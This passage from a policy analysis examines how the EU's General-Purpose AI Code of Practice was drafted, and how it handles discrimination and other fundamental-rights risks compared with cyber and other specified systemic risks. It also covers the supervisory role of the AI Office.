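The Omnibus did not create new duties to test for discrimination, but it changed who supervises many AI products. The new rules on the AI Office's competence have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

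- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, or by another company in the same corporate group;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one.

The rule on a provider's own models does not apply to AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or to certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities also remain responsible for most organisations that only use a system, such as the letting agency.

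The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, and impose fines. It can also enforce its decisions with periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It may act on complaints from the public. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

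This changes little in the letting example. A national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model, because the software company is independent of the developer. If the developer had made the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both, but the tool would still be outside the high-risk list, so the Office would have almost no rules to enforce against it.

The change could matter more for a developer's own recruitment product once the high-risk rules apply. The AI Office would then receive both complaints about the product and the developer's risk reports on the model. If several of the developer's products showed the same bias, the AI Office could trace the bias to the model and ask why the developer had not identified it as a systemic risk.

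The legislators kept the order of recital 118 for systems inside large platforms. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the platform's assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act come first, and the AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Hacker and colleagues had criticised this order in the Commission's proposal. Under recital 32, the authorities may also use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore learn from a platform's audit that a model discriminates and still need the company's consent to use that audit in a case under the AI Act.

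## How rights groups took part in writing the code

Since no other law clearly required developers to test their models for discrimination, rights groups put a good deal of effort into the code. They could comment on every public draft, but the chairs decided what went into the text. The companies didn't control the text either, but they had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign the code.

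### Who wrote and who commented

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. The European Commission appointed them in September 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Its press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the experts developed the text "with input from" over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

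The AI Act treated stakeholders unequally. Under Article 56(3), as it then stood, the AI Office could invite model providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others could "support the process". The Office gave rights groups a larger role than this wording suggested by admitting them to the working groups and the plenary, but it also held separate meetings for providers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, said one could see this combination as a compromise. He was speaking to investigators for *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl.

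Everyone could also comment in writing. The AI Office received 427 submissions in a consultation before the first draft, and the chairs received 354 on that draft and 336 on the second. These totals show that interest held up, but not whose comments changed the code, since a charity's two-page note counts the same as a company's legal brief. For the third draft, participants had 19 days, until 30 March 2025, to answer an online survey, according to the chairs' opening statement in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

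The Commission organised the process but did not think it could edit the code. A member of the European Parliament later asked it to correct the code's rules on reporting energy use, which seemed to contain exemptions that the Act does not. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify this position.

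If the Commission was right, rights groups had only the chairs to persuade. The Commission could still reject the whole code, and ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Act's former negotiators urged it to do so "if necessary". But the Commission was unlikely to reject the code over one appendix when the duties were due to apply in August.

### Provider workshops and emoji reactions

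The main complaint about access was about workshops that the chairs held only for model providers. Fifteen of the invited companies were American, nearly half of the total according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so a little over 30 were invited. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and European developers such as Mistral AI. About 350 other organisations could not attend. The investigators' sources said that nobody had sent these organisations the minutes, despite a commitment to do so.

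Rights groups attended the working group meetings and the plenary, but had limited ways to take part. Participants had to submit questions in advance on a polling platform and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said that there was no chat function and that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society had far more participants than the providers, which should have helped it in the votes, but the European Writers' Council never received the full list of participants it asked for. Its secretary general instead wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

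Small organisations also struggled with the timetable. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft came nearly a month late, without notice, and many groups had only one or two people to read it.

Civil society had its own workshop on 24 March 2025, six days before comments closed. Van der Geest said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. This was too pessimistic, since the chairs considerably strengthened the wording on rights risks before July. Still, a workshop in the autumn, when the chairs were first choosing the compulsory risks, would have been much more useful.

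The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is difficult to accept, because the Commission itself had announced the workshops with providers in December 2024. It could have defended the workshops more convincingly by explaining why the chairs needed them. Providers know how they test their models and what a proposed measure would cost, which is a good reason to consult them separately on methods, but a weaker reason to do so on whether discrimination belongs on the list.

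Google complained of the opposite imbalance in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true of the number of participants.

Access seems to have become more unequal after March. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They did not say how they knew this. Paul Nemitz had been the Commission's director for fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) view the process much more favourably overall but also found that it became less transparent. Experts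 from the working groups dated the change to around the third draft.

The evidence about the AI Office's consultants is weaker. The Office had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that on 4 June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies.

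Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and sometimes summarised written submissions for the chairs. The investigators gave no example of a biased summary, though one could do damage. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

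### What the groups asked for in the early drafts

In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe called it "backwards" to put weapons and cyber offence at the top of the list of risks and discrimination at the bottom. CDT thought the chairs had mostly considered how severe each risk was and neglected how probable it was. It argued that researchers had documented bias in existing models many times, while there was little evidence that models added much to the danger of biological or cyber attacks. It asked the chairs to rank the risks from least to most speculative, or to state that their order meant nothing.

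The sceptical half of this argument has become weaker since 2024, because models are now far more capable. It was also incomplete at the time, since an enormous harm can outweigh a low probability. But CDT did not need it, because if the evidence justifies putting discrimination on the list, it does so however dangerous the other risks are.

CDT's more specific requests were easier to satisfy. It wanted the entry on discrimination to cover any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, a test from Article 22 of the GDPR (which CDT miscited as Article 20). It also asked for three additions to the list: privacy infringements and mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material, and non-consensual intimate images.

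CDT also wanted other definitions narrowed to protect free expression. It pointed out that the analysis used to develop a vaccine can resemble the analysis used to develop a weapon, and that every political campaign is an attempt to persuade. Even filters against sexual abuse images, which it supported, could block sex education if developers designed them carelessly. A longer list of risks is not always better for rights, because each entry gives a provider a reason to restrict its model's output.

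The Center for AI and Digital Policy took part in the plenary and three of the four working groups. It asked the chairs to list "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a separate systemic risk. This category would have covered both discrimination and privacy and avoided arguments about which rights to name, but it would have given providers very little guidance on what to test.

CAIDP reacted angrily to the third draft, calling optional assessment of rights risks "UNACCEPTABLE" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act. Article 56(4) was a poor provision to cite, because it concerned the clarity of a code's objectives and commitments and the needs of interested parties, including affected people. It did not determine which risks a code had to cover. CAIDP gave better advice on drafting when it asked the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to".

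In March 2025, WITNESS, which helps people use video and technology to defend human rights, objected to letting providers alone decide which risks to assess. It wanted a standard procedure that would consider how different people actually use a model, and assessment by outsiders as the default. The third draft of the code required signatories to consult affected people only "where possible and relevant", and WITNESS thought this made those people's experience an afterthought.

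### The joint letter of March 2025

Sixteen organisations and individuals protested together in late March, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president. The text is available as the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included:

- rights organisations, among them CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online;
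- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the campaign network Avaaz;
- two organisations that work on the governance of advanced AI, Pour Demain and The Future Society;
- the European Writers' Council and several academics.

Two prominent groups did not sign: Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. CAIDP and WITNESS did not sign either, but they made much the same objections on their own, so not signing does not show that a group disagreed.

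The signatories gave six consequences of making rights risks optional:

1. Providers would select risks to assess, when they should be investigating their models to discover them.
2. Responsibility for assessment would shift to the companies that build products on the models.
3. External assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified.
4. Providers could argue that they need not tell those companies anything about risks they had not selected.
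5. The code would be unfit as a basis for later standards, because it included rights only for information.
6. The EU would diverge from an international consensus, represented by the *International AI Safety Report*.

The third consequence is the most serious in practice. CDT had also pointed out that nothing in the draft required external assessors to look for omissions in a provider's list. If a provider wrongly decided that bias was not a systemic risk of its model, the one outsider with access to the model would have had no reason to test for it. The point about standards also matters because a harmonised standard, unlike the code, gives companies a presumption of conformity, so a gap copied from the code into a standard would be much harder to challenge.

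The signatories cited a report to show international consensus. It describes bias, privacy violations and abusive sexual images as established harms of general-purpose AI. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that its editor, Yoshua Bengio, co-chaired the code's drafting, and CDT added that it classifies privacy as a systemic risk. But the report uses that term in its own way, for broad effects on society, and discusses biological weapons under a different heading. It is good evidence that these harms are real, but little evidence of what "systemic risk" means in EU law.

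The signatories then answered three arguments for the draft. The chairs had written in an explainer that they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks cited there failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta and Google left out bias and discrimination. This is a good answer, because the companies wrote the frameworks mainly to prevent catastrophes, and a code modelled on them was bound to have the same gaps.

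They answered the argument that rights risks arise mostly in finished products by saying that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks whether or not anyone else has a similar duty. They added that the way a developer trains and fine-tunes a model is itself a source of such risks. Their argument on the specificity requirement relied mostly on the letter that the Act's negotiators had sent Virkkunen a few days earlier.

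They also said they feared the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". They offered no proof, but the incentive was clear. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati thought officials were wrong to measure success by signatures. Companies must comply with the Act even if they refuse to sign the code, so the Commission was in a better position than it seemed to think.

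### Reporters Without Borders leaves

On 2 April 2025, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting of the code. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*, it cited the technology industry's overwhelming influence and the lack of safeguards for the right to information. Eunews quotes its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, as saying that the draft contained no concrete provision against the proven dangers AI poses to reliable information. He added, in French, that the organisation would not play the useful idiot.

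Bruttin exaggerated slightly. Harmful manipulation was still on the compulsory list and could cover some disinformation campaigns. However, a model that simply generates false news stories is not manipulating anybody, and the third draft listed false content only among the optional risks. His organisation's main concern therefore had the same optional status as discrimination and privacy.

The withdrawal got press attention but did not delay the code, because the code never needed the organisation's signature. Other groups had also considered withdrawing, but most stayed. A representative who asked for anonymity told Corporate Europe Observatory that their participation allowed the authorities to "rubber stamp" the process, but that they risked an even weaker text if they left.

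### What the companies wanted from the list

Google and Microsoft both wanted discrimination moved from the second draft's compulsory list to the optional one. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw their confidential papers to member states, found that they made the request in identical words. The chairs made the change in the third draft.

The investigators concluded that the companies had coordinated and that their lobbying had worked. The identical wording makes some coordination very likely, although both companies could have copied it from a trade association. It is harder to establish whether the lobbying changed the chairs' minds, because they could have noticed the difficulty with the specificity requirement without Google pointing it out. But that difficulty had not stopped them from listing discrimination in December, so industry pressure is probably part of the explanation.

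The companies generally argued that a model provider should deal only with risks it can do something about. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft in the German parliament's lobby register, called for limiting the list to risks that a provider can effectively mitigate at the model level, and warned that including others would cause confusion about who was responsible for what. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't clearly exclude discrimination, since a developer can test a model for bias and train it further if the results are bad.

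*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a second unsigned paper in the register, called for harmful manipulation to be taken off the compulsory list as well. It argued that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, depends on how companies deploy a model, and is already covered by the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. The chairs kept manipulation on the list, although they had removed discrimination for nearly the same reasons, so they were clearly willing to refuse some of what the industry wanted.

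The paper also asked for voluntary external assessment and for tests only in languages that a provider claims to support. The reason for the language limit was practical, since many languages lack good tests. But the limit matters for rights because people also use models in languages the developer never advertised, and may be treated worse in them.

In public, industry associations said little about discrimination. After the third draft, Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* reported that CCIA, which represents large technology companies, objected to the rules on copyright and transparency and to "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe, another association, objected that the Act itself did not require outside assessment. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations, in an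 open letter, called the draft encouraging but insufficient and criticised its reporting duties. Someone from a non-profit who followed the talks said that the copyright rules met far more resistance than the rules on risk. The list of risks may have been one of the easier points for the chairs to concede.

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was on the list for the provider workshops, disagreed with Google and Microsoft. After the first draft, it warned that work on the draft's main categories would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence behind them, a position close to CDT's.

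### Whether safety organisations took sides

Pour Demain and The Future Society, two organisations concerned with the most advanced AI, signed the joint letter, and Oueslati later wrote with Nemitz that the code had to protect the rights of European citizens. Such organisations could instead have seen the rights groups as competitors for the same limited attention, and CDT's first submission gave them some reason to.

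The letter's signatories asked the chairs to add rights risks and did not ask them to remove or demote any others, so an organisation that cared most about loss of control gave up nothing by signing. The signatories also shared an interest in rules that would benefit both causes, above all external assessment. The alliance might not have lasted if the chairs had limited the number of risks on the list.

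The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, did not sign. Its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, criticised the Commission for "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech" in trying to be business-friendly. In that remark he was criticising the companies' influence and did not say whether he wanted discrimination on the compulsory list. The documented opposition to the rights groups' demands came from companies. The chairs, several of whom work on AI safety, rejected some of these demands in March on legal grounds, not because they thought rights unimportant.

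### Verdicts on the final code

Before the final text was released, members of the European Parliament from several parties protested against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency rules and weaker provisions on risk assessment, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 9 July 2025. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that CCIA Europe still found the burden on providers disproportionate. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, was more positive, and its policy director praised "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act" (BSA, 2025).

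Rights groups were also divided. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS welcomed a "more balanced" text and a clearer approach to systemic risk, but thought that private interests had come before requests for stronger rights protection. It asked the Commission not to repeat the closed-door talks with industry when updating the code. Torchio and Goodger cite a harsher view from the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the letter's signatories, that the code fails to protect citizens' rights and gives providers too much freedom to shape their own compliance.

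Torchio and Goodger called the code an acceptable compromise. They were especially pleased that it no longer ranked systemic risks, but they misread the code, which still treats the four specified risks more strictly than the rest. Their recommendation to add discrimination to the appendix is also imprecise, because the appendix already included non-discrimination as an example. The change would make a difference only if discrimination were added to the four specified risks.

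The joint letter is similarly ambiguous. Its signatories asked to include rights risks in "the list of types of systemic risk", which in March meant the compulsory list. The July list headed "Types of risks" nearly matched this wording but gave the signatories much less than they wanted.

| Demand | Outcome in the final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop treating rights risks as optional (joint letter, CAIDP, WITNESS) | Partly met. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks | WITNESS welcomed a clearer and more comprehensive approach |
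| Put discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images on the compulsory list (CDT, joint letter) | Not met. All are examples that signatories "will draw upon" | Torchio and Goodger, from outside the rights groups, want discrimination added at the next revision |
| Do not leave the choice of risks to providers alone (WITNESS, joint letter) | Partly met. Four risks are fixed, and providers judge whether any others are systemic | The Ada Lovelace Institute found that providers have too much leeway in how they comply |
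| Require external assessment by default (WITNESS) | Largely met, with exemptions such as for models "similarly safe" to compliant ones | WITNESS welcomed outside testing but wanted a more robust requirement |
| Add concrete protection for reliable information (Reporters Without Borders) | Mostly not met. Manipulation is compulsory, but false content is only an example | The organisation had already left over the third draft |

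## What the final code makes a provider do about a rights risk

Suppose the developer in the letting example has signed the code and is about to release its model. The model gives lower scores to letters written in a style typical of an ethnic minority, and nobody has noticed. It is also very good at finding flaws in software, so a criminal group could use it to attack many hospitals at once. The code lets the developer stop considering the discrimination risk at an early stage, but not the cyber risk.

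The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks in general. According to the chapter text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the developer must approve this framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The developer must also identify, analyse and, if necessary, reduce each model's systemic risks before release.

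### How the developer identifies a risk

The developer must identify cyber offence as a systemic risk, because it is one of the four specified in Appendix 1.4 and Measure 2.1 requires developers to identify all four for every systemic-risk model. If the model were bad at hacking, the developer could later conclude that the risk was low, but it would still have to do the analysis.

Discrimination takes a different route:

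1. The developer lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, based on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1.
2. It analyses relevant characteristics of each risk on the list, such as its nature and its sources.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks and drops the rest.

The developer has little freedom to leave discrimination off the initial list, because non-discrimination is one of the examples that signatories "will draw upon". It has more freedom over how finely to divide the list. A single entry for discrimination could hide that gender bias has fallen between model generations while prejudice against speakers of a dialect has grown.

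The analysis gives the developer much more discretion. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act as "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics", such as whether a risk grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly or is hard to reverse. If 500 companies build ranking tools on the model, the bias easily meets the value chain condition and clearly grows with reach. But the word "essential" suggests that reach cannot compensate for a lack of specificity. The chairs did not define specificity further, so the developer can start with the most convenient reading. The AI Office may disagree, but only after it learns what the developer decided.

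The order of the steps makes this worse. The detailed testing rules in Measure 3.2 apply only to systemic risks that the developer has already identified. Before that point, the developer has to consider research, relevant information about its own and similar models, and incident reports, but it doesn't have to test for bias. It could therefore read a few studies with mixed results, conclude that advanced models discriminate about as much as weaker ones, and drop the risk without testing its own model. That would be a poor way to assess a "possible" systemic risk under Article 55.

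Two of the code's recitals count against such a quick dismissal. In the first, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when identifying systemic risks. This matters if many more companies will soon use models to rank people. In the second, signatories agree that, if there is doubt about Appendix 1, they will interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. These recitals would help the AI Office in a dispute, but neither requires a particular test.

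The AI Office can also influence the initial list directly. Signatories must take into account relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel communicates to them, including through public releases. If the Office published evidence that advanced models increasingly penalise certain dialects, every signatory would have to consider it. Publishing that evidence would be much easier than amending the code to make discrimination a fifth specified risk.

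### From scenarios to safeguards

If the developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, the procedure is much the same as for the cyber risk. The table shows how each step might look. The cyber column always applies, but the discrimination column applies only if the developer has identified that risk as systemic.

| Step | Cyber risk | Discrimination risk | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
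| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | A criminal group attacks many hospitals at once | Hundreds of ranking tools reject the same applicants | How many scenarios to write, and in how much detail |
| Background research (Measure 3.1) | Past attacks and interviews with security experts | Studies of dialect bias and interviews with members of the minority | Which methods to use and how deeply to investigate |
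| Model tests (Measure 3.2) | Attacks on simulated hospital networks | Thousands of pairs of letters that differ only in style | Which state-of-the-art methods fit the risk |
| Estimate (Measure 3.4) | Likelihood of an attack and resulting damage | Likelihood of wrongful rejection and harm to those rejected | Whether to give numbers or a label such as "moderate" |
| Acceptance (Measure 4.1) | Measurable tiers of capability | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | Where to set the limit and, for discrimination, whether tiers are suitable |
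| Safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Refusing certain requests, or limiting access to vetted users | Further training, or bias tests for companies that build on the model | Which safeguards are appropriate |

The chairs wrote the testing rules largely with misuse and hidden capabilities in mind. Appendix 3 requires the developer to try to bring out the full range of what its model can do, with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it. That makes sense for hacking, where one expert attacker may matter more than a million ordinary users. But the bias in the letting tool appears when a company uses the model normally, and an expert who pushes the model to its limits could easily miss it.

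Another rule in the same appendix is better suited to discrimination. The developer's tests must match the context in which it expects people to use the model, including products that it knows companies have built on similar models. If it knows that customers use the model to rank people, it should test how the model ranks them, and not only whether it assumes that a nurse is a woman. But the rule doesn't help much if the developer doesn't know that rental agencies use its model.

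The testers must also know the subject. The code gives a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications. A developer testing for bias would therefore need people who understand discrimination, and could not rely on security engineers alone. The code also requires the developer to give testers enough time, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The chairs considered 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

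In its report to the AI Office, the developer must compare each systemic risk under two conditions: with safeguards in place, and with the model "fully elicited", meaning tested for the full range of its behaviour. This comparison could help the AI Office see whether training had removed a bias or only made it less visible.

### Deciding how much discrimination is acceptable

For cyber offence, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For instance, a model in the second tier might help an amateur exploit known flaws, while a model in the third could find unknown flaws in well-defended networks without human help. For each risk with tiers, the developer must also outline in the framework the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has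 already reached.

Tiers defined by capabilities suit discrimination badly, because bias is a tendency and a more capable model may be more or less biased than its predecessor. The tiers may take tendencies into account, but they must still be defined by capabilities, so the developer can fairly argue that they are unsuitable. In that case, Measure 4.1 lets it use "other appropriate" criteria, which it isn't allowed to do for the four specified risks. The measure doesn't require those criteria to be measurable, and the developer doesn't have to forecast when the risk will get worse.

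How much this matters depends on the criteria the developer chooses. A strict developer might require average scores for the two styles of letter to differ by at most one percentage point in each of ten common uses. Another might only promise to keep bias "in line with industry practice". Both would have to justify how their criteria keep the risk acceptable and include a safety margin for uncertainty. The AI Office could reject the second developer's justification as too weak, but the code sets no threshold that the developer would have to meet.

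A provider faces the same consequences for an unacceptable risk of discrimination as for an unacceptable risk of hacking. Under Measure 4.2, it may not proceed until the risk is acceptable. It may have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or withdraw a model already on the market. This is stronger protection than most discrimination law provides before anyone has suffered harm. But because only identified risks can delay a release, the provider has a commercial reason not to identify discrimination as a systemic risk.

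### Outside evaluators and the record of decisions

Independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, must test the model for each systemic risk. The developer may go without independent evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, or if it has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

This second exception works better for hacking than for bias. The developer compares the two models' scores on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk. A low score on a hacking benchmark is reassuring, but general ability is a poor measure of prejudice. There must also be no known differences in the models' tendencies that would materially increase the risk, but a difference in bias stays unknown unless someone tests for it. Any model that was on the market before the code's publication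 can serve as a reference, even if nobody has tested it for bias, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. The evaluators can publish their findings, usually after a delay of at most 30 business days, and the developer must not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. University researchers who study discrimination would benefit greatly. But the access is for assessing systemic risks, so a developer that has not identified discrimination as one has no clear duty to give these researchers access. The joint letter of March 2025 warned of this problem, which remains in the final text.

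The developer reports its work to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe how it looked for systemic risks among the five types, including risks to fundamental rights, even if it found none. The measure does not clearly require a reason for each rejected risk, so a developer might explain at length why it dropped discrimination, or write only that it reviewed the list and found nothing further. Either way, Measure 10.1 requires the developer to record the key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

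The public learns much less. Developers must publish summaries of their framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level account of the results and safeguards but need not cover the risks the developer rejected, so a tenants' association could read it and still not know whether anyone had looked for the bias.

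### Rights among the sources of risk

The code returns to rights in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories have to consider sources like these when they decide which risks are systemic. They include:

- capabilities that could cause "the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights";
- discriminatory bias;
- misalignment with human values, with disregard for fundamental rights as an example;
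- "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same situation would have;
- the number of businesses and people who use the model.

The entry on lawlessness covers the letting example surprisingly well. A human employee who marked down letters for an ethnic minority's style of writing could make the agency liable for discrimination. A model that does the same is arguably acting without regard to the duty not to discriminate, whatever its developer intended.

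The chairs listed discriminatory bias as a source of systemic risk, which is different from a systemic risk itself. They also listed the ability to use tools and to process images, and these abilities don't make every model that has them dangerous. A developer can accept that its model has a discriminatory bias and still decide that the resulting risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

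By including the entry on capabilities, the chairs accepted that some rights violations come from what a model can do and not only from its tendencies. For example, a model that could identify anonymous critics of a government from scattered posts might threaten privacy because it reasons better than weaker models. For such a risk, it would be hard to use the specificity requirement as a general reason for leaving rights out.

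The developer must also take harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions fundamental rights, through the whole procedure. That includes capability tiers, so the developer will mainly measure how well its model persuades or deceives people. A persuasion score does not show whether the persuasion violates anyone's rights, since a model might get the same score for persuading people to buy insurance as for persuading them not to vote.

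### Reporting an infringement within 15 days

The duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on which risks the developer identified. If it had dropped discrimination from its list and its model then helped cause an infringement, it would still have to tell the AI Office. Measure 9.3 sets the following deadlines for an initial report:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
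| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Infringement of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period begins when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model caused the infringement, even indirectly. Harm to health or property must be "serious", but the text does not set that condition for an infringement of rights. On a literal reading, one unlawful rejection could be enough, although a risk of discrimination counts as systemic only if it can spread "at scale".

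Suppose a rejected tenant sues the letting agency and wins, and a newspaper reports that the agency relied on the model's scores. The developer is supposed to watch the media, research papers and incident databases for such cases. Once it learned of this one, it would have 15 days to describe the harm, the people affected and the chain of events. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

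The report would also reopen the question of which risks are systemic. The developer has to take serious incidents into account when it identifies risks, and an incident can be a reason to update its framework and Model Report. After several similar court cases, the developer could hardly keep saying, without testing, that the model presented no systemic risk of discrimination.

This is a useful second chance, but it comes late and depends on somebody discovering the infringement. A hospital usually notices quickly when attackers have shut down its computers, whereas an applicant who is discriminated against sees only a rejection. The incidents reported to the AI Office will therefore probably understate discrimination much more than cyberattacks.

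### Who signed and what they have published

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including American developers such as Google and OpenAI and European ones such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. The number is a poor guide to how many follow the rules on systemic risk, because companies without systemic-risk models can also sign. The Commission explains that the Safety and Security chapter is optional for these companies, and that those signing it should specify which models they will apply it to.

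xAI, whose Grok chatbot later produced sexual images of real people without their consent, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Although it did not sign the other two chapters, it accepted this one in full, including the duty to consider privacy and sexual images when it identifies risks.

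The main developers' frameworks grew out of company policies on catastrophic risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five of these frameworks with the code. The versions it uses for Anthropic and OpenAI date from May and April 2025, before the final code existed, while Google DeepMind's and xAI's were published shortly after it. A company that starts from such a policy already has much of what it needs for weapons and cyber offence, but it may have to develop its approach to discrimination from scratch.

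OpenAI has since published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document specifically about its legal duties. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the code and the company's framework under California's law on frontier AI, which concerns catastrophic risks. In its announcement, OpenAI says the document covers areas "including" cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These are exactly the four specified risks. Because "including" leaves room for others, the announcement is not evidence that OpenAI considered discrimination and rejected it, but it does show which risks the company thought worth naming.

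Anthropic's emphasis is similar. When it explained its decision to sign the code, it said the required frameworks would build on its own policy and include assessing catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

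Writing one document to satisfy both laws is efficient, but it could make rights easier to overlook. The Californian law gives a company no reason to assess everyday discrimination, so the document will naturally concentrate on the risks the two laws share. An example framework published by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has this focus even though it is based mainly on the code's Safety and Security chapter. It is written from the perspective of a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks", though METR warned that the text might not fully comply with the code.

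These announcements and templates are weak evidence of what companies do about rights. Better evidence would be in the full frameworks and Model Reports, where each company has to describe how it identified its risks. The code requires companies to give these documents to the AI Office, but not to the public. Whether signatories take discrimination seriously therefore depends a good deal on what the Office asks them.

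### What the AI Office has asked since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the chairs had supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. This shortage matters if the Office has to choose between investigating cyberattacks and checking how companies dealt with discrimination.

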